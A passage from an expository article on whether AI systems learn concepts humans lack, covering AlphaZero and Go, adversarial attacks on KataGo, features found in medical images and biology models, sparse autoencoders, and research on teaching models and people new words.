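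One could test this more directly by predicting AlphaZero's choices in the puzzles from known human concepts alone, letting their weights vary with the type of position. If adding the new vectors still improved the predictions, the case for new concepts would be stronger. Otherwise, new weights on the human concepts would be enough to explain the choices. The human concepts would have to come from strong players, since Stockfish 8's formulas leave out much of what a grandmaster knows.

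Verbal descriptions of concepts also need testing. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) checks whether the ideas in an explanation of an engine's move still separate good positions from bad ones in continuations that were not used to produce the explanation. Eight language models often explained moves with surface-level observations that did not carry over well to the new continuations. An explanation can pass this test without describing how the engine chose the move, since it only has to identify something true about the positions.

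The evidence so far fits new ways of weighting and combining existing concepts at least as well as it fits wholly new concepts. Schut and colleagues don't have to decide between the two, because they count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge too. That is reasonable if the aim is to help grandmasters improve, but the distinction matters more to someone who wants to know whether human vocabulary is enough to describe what a model does.

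### Move 37

Schut and colleagues' main example of knowledge that only a machine had comes from Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They try to surround territory and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had learned the game partly from human games. In March 2016, it played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

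AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would have played it. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that DeepMind's engineers found the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

The 1 in 10,000 estimate is evidence that people rarely played such a move in such a position, but not that they lacked the concept behind it. The move was a shoulder hit, a familiar way of pressing on an opponent's stone from diagonally above. It was strange because AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, where players thought it conceded too much territory. Like the bishop plan in chess, it may have been a known idea that people had wrongly ruled out in that setting.

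### How Go players changed

Professional Go players soon had strong programs to study with, so Go offers a much larger, though less controlled, test of whether people can learn from superhuman play. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, before and after the first strong Go program became publicly available in February 2017. They focused on standard patterns, the first eight alternating moves in a corner, which players had refined over centuries.

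The patterns that had been most popular quickly fell out of use. A pattern that had almost never appeared before became the most common, and soon accounted for 18.7% of all patterns played. Play also became more uniform. The share of the four most common patterns had been about 8–13% for 15 years, and it rose to as much as 37%.

The best players changed their play the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth of professionals played, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs show which moves are good but not why, so a player needs a lot of knowledge to learn from the programs. That fits Schut and colleagues' decision to teach world champions. But the best players may also have had more time to study with the programs, or more to gain from it.

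There was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but the change was so sudden after years of stability that it is hard to think of another explanation. It is less clear whether the players learned new concepts or only memorised new openings.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared the quality of moves by professionals and a superhuman program, and concluded that players had adapted to AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that players' decisions became better and more novel after superhuman programs arrived. Even among moves that didn't match the program's first choice, quality rose sharply.

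This is evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation. It doesn't rule out other kinds, since players may have remembered a program's second choice, or reached more familiar positions because they had memorised the opening. Still, it makes it more likely that they learned something they could apply to new positions.

The change also complicates comparing models with experts. A Go player from 2015 and one from 2021 may both be leading professionals, but the second has studied with programs for years. Every professional may now know a concept that only a machine had in 2016. Researchers who use experts as their target group would need to say when the experts learned the game as well as how good they are.

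### When a superhuman player is wrong

When a superhuman program and a human expert disagree, the program doesn't always have the better concept. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives an example. The researchers trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs.

The adversary's most effective strategy is to let KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo fails to defend the ring while it still can, and loses all of the stones in it. The strategy worked even when KataGo ran up to ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use it without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

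KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by training the program on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A retrained adversary won 65% of its games against a version of KataGo from December 2023. After further defensive training, another adversary won 56% against a version from May 2024, even though KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The new attacks used rings of different shapes, and the researchers said a human would find them all easy to handle.

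Human players' concept of a group's safety applies to rings as well as to other shapes. KataGo judges safety extremely well in ordinary games but fails on rings. It may rely on several rules of thumb that together resemble the human concept on ordinary boards, or it may have something like the general concept and compute it wrongly for rings. The losses alone don't show which explanation is right. In either case, self-play training would not have corrected the fault if rings rarely occurred in KataGo's own games.

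A mistake of this kind could also pass both filters that Schut and colleagues used. A student network could learn it, because the researchers scored students on whether they chose the same move as AlphaZero, not on whether the move was good. It could also count as new, because strong human players wouldn't make it, so it would be missing from their games. Grandmasters who learned it would then have scored higher on the final test.

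There is no sign that any of the 13 chess concepts was a mistake of this kind, and AlphaZero's search would have exposed many errors. Checking the plans with a different engine would catch more. But the ring strategy beat several Go programs, so even agreement between engines would not prove that the plans are sound.

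## Are the unfamiliar features found in medicine and biology knowledge or artefacts?

Researchers can test a surprising chess move by playing on from it, but a surprising pattern in a photograph of an eye is harder to check. The pattern may be an artefact, a feature that predicts well in the available data because of how the data were made rather than what is being studied. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model can predict illness partly by recognising that machine's images. Testing the model's accuracy on the same hospital's records won't reveal the problem.

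### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease, but they don't learn to tell a man's retina from a woman's. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and found that they could predict sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that, given a random man and a random woman, the model has a 97% chance of rating the man as more likely to be male. Guessing would give 50%.

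Poplin and colleagues tested the networks on 12,026 and 999 other patients, but these came from the same two sources as the training data. Results elsewhere have been lower. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the accuracy of a model by Korot and co-workers fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, reached an AUC of 0.80 with a mixed group of clinic patients. Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, reached 0.92 with new models trained and tested on separate groups drawn from 45,247 people in Germany. So the signal exists in several populations, but some of what a network learns in one place doesn't apply in another.

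To find out what in a retinal photograph indicates a person's sex, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on only about 3,300 photographs. Its AUCs were 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. They looked at maps of the regions that most affected its answers, and at photographs altered to make the network more confident of one sex. In the "male" versions, thick, vessel-like tubes appeared and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, became sharper.

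These pictures suggested 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. Men's retinas had more vessel branches, more branching points, greater total vessel length, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina and a darker area around the optic disc.

The differences shrank a lot between the two tests. The largest, in the number of branches, fell from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27. If the measurements follow a bell curve, someone shown a man's eye and a woman's who always chose the one with more branches as the man's would be right only about 58% of the time. Some patients also seem to have contributed more than one photograph, which makes the two weakest results, both only just significant, less certain.

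Delavari and colleagues then asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs to pick the man's eye in each of 100 pairs. Both groups scored 52%, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, with descriptions of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, both scored 66%. A score on pairs is directly comparable with an AUC, so the trained participants came close to the network that had inspired the training but remained far below Poplin and colleagues' 0.97.

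It isn't clear that people improved by using the five differences. Someone who measured and combined them perfectly would pick the man in about 65% of pairs if the differences were independent. The real limit is probably lower because they overlap. For example, a retina with more branches usually has a greater length of vessels. People may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs, or the test photographs may have shown larger differences than the 400 did. A group that practised without the descriptions would have helped separate these explanations.

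Years of experience gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, in which beginners matched professionals once someone pointed out the right feature. In both cases, finding the feature was apparently harder than learning to see it.

Much of the signal that predicts sex may lie in features that ophthalmologists already measure. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) used a formula that combines 42 ordinary measurements, such as the angles of vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. In 1,653 eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima, it predicted sex with a score of 80.4%. They call this accuracy and compare it with 97% for AI, but both figures appear to be AUCs. If so, a new weighting of familiar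 features raises the AUC from 0.5, which is chance, to 0.80, and the remaining increase to 0.97 is unexplained. Yamashita and colleagues still describe the responsible features as elusive.

The follow-up studies agree better on colour than on vessels. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports higher green and blue intensities in women's retinas, which fits Delavari and colleagues' finding that the area around the disc is darker in men. Roa and colleagues found slightly denser vessels in women, although they measured a different region and couldn't correct for eye size. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found no sex difference in vessel density near the centre of the retina, but found that women's retinas were thinner there, even after accounting for eye length.

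Sex hormones are one possible cause. Yamashita and colleagues report that their method scored 56.3% in children aged about eight and a half and 73.1% at eleven and a half, around the start of puberty. But doctors haven't yet learned much about disease from the formula. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had more "feminine" retinas in a simple comparison, but when the researchers analysed all the factors together, only sex was related to the score.

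In a later study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) looked for sex differences in diabetic eye disease. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar, and a network still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.75. The maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. That may mean the disease takes different forms in men and women, but the maps only show where the network gets its information and don't identify what that information is.

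### Recorded race in X-rays

Race is a harder case than sex in retinal images, because bodies differ by sex, whereas race is a social category and the labels record how patients describe themselves. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from about 680,000 chest X-rays in three collections. The AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from a different one. Radiologists widely believe they can't predict race from X-rays, but the paper's main results don't include a test of whether they can.

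Gichoya and colleagues tested many explanations for how networks predict race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. Networks still predicted race well when trained on images from a single hospital location or one type of equipment, or when given only a ninth of the image. They also did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that these were X-rays.

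The team's conclusion that the networks weren't relying on proxies for race goes further than the evidence. No suspected proxy explained the result alone, and neither did one combination, but others might. When the researchers trained a network on data with equal rates of disease in each group, the reported AUC was only 0.75. That suggests some reliance on differences in disease rates, although balancing a dataset usually makes it smaller, which could also lower the score.

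Later work found signs of race in how hospitals take and process the images. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues reduced each x-ray to a count of the pixels at each shade of grey, which removed all anatomy. The counts alone predicted race better than chance, though less well than whole images. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter showed that technical settings changed the networks' predictions of race. Adjusting for differences in these settings, without using patients' race, also reduced a known tendency to miss disease in some groups.

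*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) generated altered X-rays to find which visible attributes changed a network's answer. More conspicuous bones raised the estimated probability that a patient was Black, while a larger upper lung and higher collarbones lowered it. A panel of experts suspected that the height of the collarbones reflected whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. But that explanation predicted the opposite of the observed effect, as did another based on curvature of the spine.

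*RadDiff* (2026) compares sets of X-rays and describes their differences in words. It concludes that non-biological factors largely drive the prediction of race. This is plausible, but a cue that differs between groups may not be necessary for the prediction. To test whether it is, researchers would have to remove the cue, retrain the network and measure how far its accuracy falls. Differences in imaging practice clearly explain part of the result, but nobody has yet shown how much anatomy explains.

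A network that can predict race may not use it when diagnosing disease. However, MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes research in which the models that best predicted demographic groups also had the largest accuracy gaps between groups. This suggests that the models used race as a shortcut.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) suggests that at least some of these gaps have a simpler cause, the use of a single cut-off for calling a scan abnormal. Across 299 models, it found no significant racial difference in AUC at either of two hospitals, so the models ranked sick and healthy patients about equally well within each group. But the single cut-off gave the groups different rates of false alarms. This gap was about as large when the image-processing part of the model started from random weights (0.093) as when it was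 first trained on ordinary data (0.089), so it is unlikely to have come from a representation of race learned in earlier training.

### Tumour cells beside fat

The colon cancer network predicted who would die of the disease, which doctors care about more directly. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Ellery Wulczyn and co-workers trained it on microscope slides from 3,652 patients. On new patients, its AUC for five-year survival was a modest 0.70 or so, but it added to what doctors could predict from nine standard facts about the patient and tumour.

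The team then used a separate image model to sort small patches of the slides into groups of similar appearance, and checked which groups were associated with a poor prediction. The group with the strongest association showed clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the team named the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF. The amount of TAF in a patient's slides predicted survival even without the network.

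People could recognise TAF easily. Wulczyn and co-workers showed 200 patches to two pathologists, who were 87.0% and 90.5% accurate at judging whether a patch contained it. Three people from outside their specialty scored between 90.0% and 95.5%. As with the retina, expertise gave no visible advantage, though five people are too few to say much.

TAF is probably not a machine-only concept, because in the same year pathologists described a very similar marker, SARIFA, which they had found by looking at slides. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* explains that a colon tumour has this marker if at least five tumour cells directly touch fat cells. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* finds striking similarities between SARIFA and TAF. A researcher who compared TAF with the concepts of the average pathologist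 in 2020 would have counted it as alien, even though a few specialists were already describing something close to it.

### How sparse autoencoders find features

Wulczyn and co-workers found TAF by sorting image patches. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations, looks for features inside the network itself. It rebuilds each list of activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. One common version minimises

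‖**x** − (f₁**d**₁ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ)‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

Here **x** is the list of activations, each **d** is a direction of length 1 in the dictionary, and each f, which can't be negative, measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose a toy network has two activations, with values (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly using either 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. The penalty is lower for the single feature, because its total is 5 rather than 7. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the network has activations, because a network can store more features than activations if only a few features are present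 at once.

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. Someone still has to work out what those features are.

### Features in protein and DNA models

*InterPLM* (2024) applied this method to ESM-2, a model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. It found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to another molecule, compared with up to 46 single activations per layer.

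Some features activated on proteins that lacked the expected label in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Often the activation was correct and the label was missing. For example, a feature for a pattern found in a family of enzymes activated on a protein that had the pattern listed in another database but not in Swiss-Prot. Finding missing labels is useful for biologists, but it extends a known concept to another protein rather than revealing a new concept.

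*InterPLM* also tested a version of ESM-2 with scrambled weights. Features for individual amino acids still appeared, because the autoencoder could recover them from the input, but features for more complex concepts did not. Features with no known meaning need the same check, since they may reflect patterns in the data that the network never learned to use.

The Arc Institute's Evo 2 models DNA sequences, as ESM-2 models protein sequences. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, the sites where certain proteins attach to DNA, and prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial genomes. The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 26 of the model, according to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*.

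ScienceBlog also describes an Evo 2 feature that activated on spacers. These are short pieces of DNA that bacteria keep in their genomes, often copied from viruses that attacked them. Biologists had worked out years earlier where spacers come from, but nobody had given the model that explanation.

Most of the published evidence concerns features that biologists can already name, partly because those are the easiest to score. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features by how well they identify known concepts. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that autoencoder features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 comparisons, as judged against human annotations. A new feature and a meaningless one would both score badly on such a test, so it can't distinguish between them.

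Laboratory experiments could show whether an unfamiliar feature is knowledge or an artefact, but those reported with Evo 2 didn't test this. The model generated DNA designed to be more or less accessible to other molecules in the cell, and the results matched the designs. Other predictive models had guided the generation, so the results don't confirm that any unannotated feature is knowledge.

### Can a feature be real if people can't see it?

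In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that networks routinely use real patterns that people can't see. Their evidence came from adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. They argued that these changes alter features that do predict the right answer in ordinary pictures, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions.

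"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines useful and robust features for pictures in two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over pictures x is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after someone makes the small change to each picture that lowers y · f(x) the most. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

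Their main experiment had three steps.

1. Take a picture of, say, a dog and change it slightly so that a network classifies it as a cat.
2. Label the changed picture "cat", although it still looks like a dog to people, and do the same for the whole training set with randomly chosen categories.
3. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set would look randomly mislabelled. Yet the new network correctly classified 63% of ordinary test pictures from a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing would get 10% right. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so at least some of them carried information about real cats.

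Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year by constructing adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful. So some adversarial examples exploit predictive features and others are just errors. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment used training and test pictures from the same collection, so it shows that the features predict well within that collection, but they could still depend on how the pictures were gathered or compressed.

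The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that a feature could be an artefact, rather than a plain error or a property of the object. Such artefacts arise when real patterns interact with the way a network processes them, much as sunlight produces a flare in a camera lens. It would be a mistake to take the flare for an object in the scene, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner suggests that scientists should learn where such artefacts come from before deciding whether to discard them.

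Whether a feature counts as knowledge depends on what people want to know, so they have to choose their question before testing the feature. An X-ray machine's exposure settings are an artefact for anyone studying anatomy, but they are evidence for someone investigating whether hospitals image Black and white patients differently.

### Testing whether a feature is genuine

Five tests can then narrow down the explanation, roughly in order of difficulty.

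1. **New sites and instruments.** The feature should still predict at hospitals and on machines that played no part in training. Artefacts can survive this if the new hospitals have the same habits.
2. **Suspected confounders.** Researchers match the groups on other likely causes, or remove those causes, and check that the prediction survives. This works only for causes that somebody has thought of.
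3. **Intervention.** Researchers change the feature alone and see whether the model's answer changes. The change has to look natural, or the model may react to traces of editing. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) added or removed signs of diabetic eye disease so convincingly that six ophthalmologists and four AI experts struggled to pick out the altered images.
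4. **Mechanism.** Somebody explains how the thing studied produces the feature, in a way that other evidence can contradict.
5. **A new prediction.** The feature correctly predicts something that wasn't in the training data, preferably something that would be surprising if the feature were an artefact.

No single test is enough. KataGo's judgment of safety worked in game after game and still failed on rings.

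The tumour-adipose feature (TAF) does fairly well on the first test. Several research groups have found that contact between tumour and fat is associated with worse outcomes in patients from different hospitals, whether a network or a pathologist assessed the slides. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, which pools the studies of the pathologists' version, also found a higher risk with widespread TAF than with a small area. But every study it pooled was retrospective, meaning that the patients' outcomes had already happened when the researchers studied them.

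Tumour depth is the obvious confounder. Much of the fat around the colon lies outside its muscular wall, so a tumour that touches fat has often grown deep, and doctors already know that deep tumours are more dangerous. The pooled analysis used estimates that adjusted for other risk factors.

A network trained to predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes also provides evidence. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports that the network's strongest feature was inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells. That study covered only deep tumours, while Brockmoeller and co-workers had found a similar feature in shallow ones. Depth therefore can't be the whole explanation, although inflamed fat and TAF aren't quite the same.

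The evidence from intervention is the weakest. Wulczyn and co-workers showed that patches with TAF tended to have high risk scores, but not that the survival network would lower its score if the fat were removed. They could test this by replacing the fat in an image with other tissue, though even a clear result would only show what the network uses. To learn whether contact between tumour and fat harms patients, biologists would need to interfere with it in living tissue, for example by stopping tumour cells in animals from taking up fat.

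A plausible mechanism is that the cancer uses neighbouring fat as fuel, which would fit with studies linking SARIFA to tumours with altered fat metabolism and immune activity. But the cause could also run the other way, with aggressive tumours reaching fat more often because the surrounding tissue fails to wall them off.

SARIFA is associated with worse outcomes in stomach cancer as well as colon cancer, and there is early evidence of the same link in pancreatic and prostate cancer. But for the last two, researchers had to choose a different cut-off for how much contact counts. Any marker will look better than it is if the cut-off is chosen to fit the same patients it is tested on.

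On this evidence, TAF is very likely real knowledge about which patients are at risk, but it does not yet explain why they are. In a better test, pathologists would score the feature in new patients before anyone knows the outcome, using a cut-off fixed in advance.

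## Can people learn or name a model's concepts?

Once Wulczyn and co-workers named the tumour-adipose feature, pathologists had a word for something they could learn to see. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need many more new words to understand AI.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from two overlapping sets, what humans know and what machines know. They expect even the concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single activation that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word for it would remind researchers that the network's concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. New words also save effort. Without the word "house", people would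 have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form the word "houseboat".

This claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The three researchers accept that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, but they expect some descriptions to be long and cumbersome, so new words would be convenient rather than necessary. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans improved without having names for those plans.

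The paper also describes a way to teach a model a new word. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding.

1. Add a new token with its own embedding, which can start as a copy of an existing word's.
2. Write prompts that contain the new word, and pair each with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
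3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the responses that show the concept. Leave all the model's other weights alone.

Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the word out.

One of the new words replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". On the test questions, Gemma, a small language model from Google, produced the requested length much more often with the new word than with "ensure", which never worked.

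Another word stood for diversity. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7. As a result, 100 of Gemma's guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the new word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

Both of these words convey a human concept to a model. To convey a model's concept to people, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma score several of its own responses to each question, then trained a word for Gemma's concept of "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, and refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely *not* good. On average, Gemma scored the "good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.

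Gemma seems to favour effusive answers over refusals. This is useful to know, but the researchers learned it by reading the responses and could state it in plain English.

### Models that describe their own words

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma on new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. The training used only examples, with no definitions. When they asked Gemma what the words meant, it described the responses for the "wrong answer" word as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

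To check such descriptions, the researchers put them in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the original effect remained:

score = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

For instance, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Its ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", its answers averaged 15.8 sentences, which gives a score of (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65%. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

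Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models consistently but, to people, seems unrelated. They didn't test that on people, though, and a person asked to give "a lack answer" might also keep it short. Not every odd request has this effect, since "record", another of Gemma's suggestions, scored 0%.

Across the seven concepts, the new words scored 92% on average and Gemma's first synonyms scored 25%. Longer descriptions, which Gemini wrote after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, scored 83%. But a description can score well and still mislead a human reader. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, even though it called for randomly chosen words or strings of characters, which are only one kind of wrong answer.

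Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two new words into Mistral 7B, another small model, and compared them with ordinary instructions. For short answers, the new word scored 95.5% and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word scored 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Existing English was good enough here, as one would expect for concepts people already have, so the case for new words depends on concepts people don't have.

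When asked about the new word for child-friendly answers, Mistral sometimes made up words, such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suggest that these were garbled versions of the new word, which the model produced because its training had included the word in prompts but not in responses. If so, the made-up words are not names for machine concepts.

### Using a word without understanding it

The most machine-like concept in this work is "likely", the name Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues give to answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. The trained word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. A user can now ask for a likely answer without knowing what makes an answer likely.

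A user who took "likely" to mean "short" would have misjudged some answers. Someone might make that guess because 63% of the answers to "likely" were also short. But when the researchers asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, 24% were likely and only 4% were short, so at least a fifth were likely without being short.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A better test of understanding is whether a person can predict how the concept applies to new cases. For example, one could show people pairs of answers, before and after they have worked with the word, and ask which answer Gemini gives a higher probability. The scores above measure what models do with a word or description, so we can't tell from them whether people would pass this test.

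### A model that teaches its user

The prediction test comes from Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They propose that a language model should teach people its concepts as a good tutor would. The model would track over a conversation what the user knows and misunderstands, and use this to decide what to explain next.

They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk, which could give players help that the grandmasters didn't have. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and then set puzzles slightly too hard for that player to solve alone. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the range of tasks that a learner can do only with help.

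But a model may not be able to explain its own concepts. Kim and colleagues note that models often have little insight into why they do well or badly, just as fluent speakers struggle to state the grammar of their own language. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation behind an answer, and that results are hard to reproduce because they depend on the path each conversation takes. A user could form a clear but false idea of the concept. Testing the user's predictions would catch many such errors if someone other than the model chose the test cases.

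Kim and colleagues illustrate the proposal with hypothetical examples, and most of the evidence on it is indirect. *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability*, a meta-analysis of 217 studies of simulation-based learning in higher education, found that support worked better when the computer adapted it than when learners chose it. But the simulations taught skills that people already understood.

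*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an online experiment on reasoning that a model writes with its user in mind. Participants checked a model's answers to mathematical word problems. The researchers measured how often people correctly judged an answer right or wrong, and how often their feedback led the model to correct a mistake. This is a good test of whether an explanation helps people check an answer, but it can't show whether a model can teach an unfamiliar concept, because the problems need only school mathematics.

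### When a better-matched teacher wins

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the match between teacher and student matters. In its task, GRADE, a teacher and a student see the same items on a grid, possibly in different places. The teacher labels one item from each category, and the student has to work out the rest. The researchers can make the teacher less accurate by giving it wrong labels, and less well matched to the student by shuffling its grid.

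The four physics problems show why it matters whether a student groups problems the way the teacher does. A teacher who groups them by principle might correctly tell students that A needs energy and D needs forces. A student who also groups them by principle will correctly extend "energy" to C and "forces" to B. But a novice who sees A and B as alike, and C and D as alike, will wrongly extend "energy" to B and "forces" to C.

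As in this example, the simulated students gave each new item the label of the nearest labelled item. They often did better with a well-matched teacher who made mistakes than with an accurate teacher who was poorly matched.

Computer teachers then taught 480 people online. The items were blank squares or stick-figure dinosaurs, and the categories were the quarters or the columns of the grid. People generally scored higher with better-matched teachers. With columns, the correlation between match and average accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs and 0.59 for the blank squares. Only the dinosaur correlation was statistically significant, and each correlation used only six levels of match. Some people ignored the nearest-label rule and filled in the grid with patterns of tiles.

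Sucholutsky and colleagues tested people only with teachers who made no errors. They then simulated errors by randomly changing some of the correct answers and marking the same responses again. They report that, with this scoring, people did about as well with a teacher who made no errors and had a match of 0.3 as with one who was wrong 40% of the time and had a match of 0.8.

That makes the trade-off partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a share *a* of a student's answers agree with what the teacher believes, and the teacher is wrong about a share *e* of the items. With four categories and random errors, the student's expected accuracy is

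*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/3

The second term counts answers that differ from the teacher's belief but happen to be right. If a well-matched teacher gets *a* to 0.9 but is wrong 40% of the time, the student scores about 55%. A perfectly accurate but poorly matched teacher does worse only if the mismatch pulls the student's score below that. If the well-matched teacher is wrong just 10% of the time, the threshold rises to 81%. So the less accurate teacher is better when mismatch would lower the student's score more than that teacher's errors do. In a real lesson, errors might do more harm than this, because students could notice contradictions and stop trusting the teacher.

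Matching a whole class is also harder than matching a single student. In further simulations, teachers who chose examples to suit their students did well with one student, but results fell quickly as the class grew and the students' groupings became more varied. Another simulation assigned 1,000 students to 30 teachers. Assigning them by both the teacher's accuracy and the match between teacher and student gave an average score of 39%, the same as sending everyone to the most accurate teacher. The top tenth of students scored 61% rather than 57%, while the bottom tenth scored 24% rather than 25%.

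GRADE also leaves out an important part of education, because its simulated students never change how they group things. A physics teacher may begin with inclines and springs because beginners notice them, but wants students to eventually see that A belongs with C. Students would not learn this from a teacher that always grouped things as novices do.

### Why one explanation doesn't suit everyone

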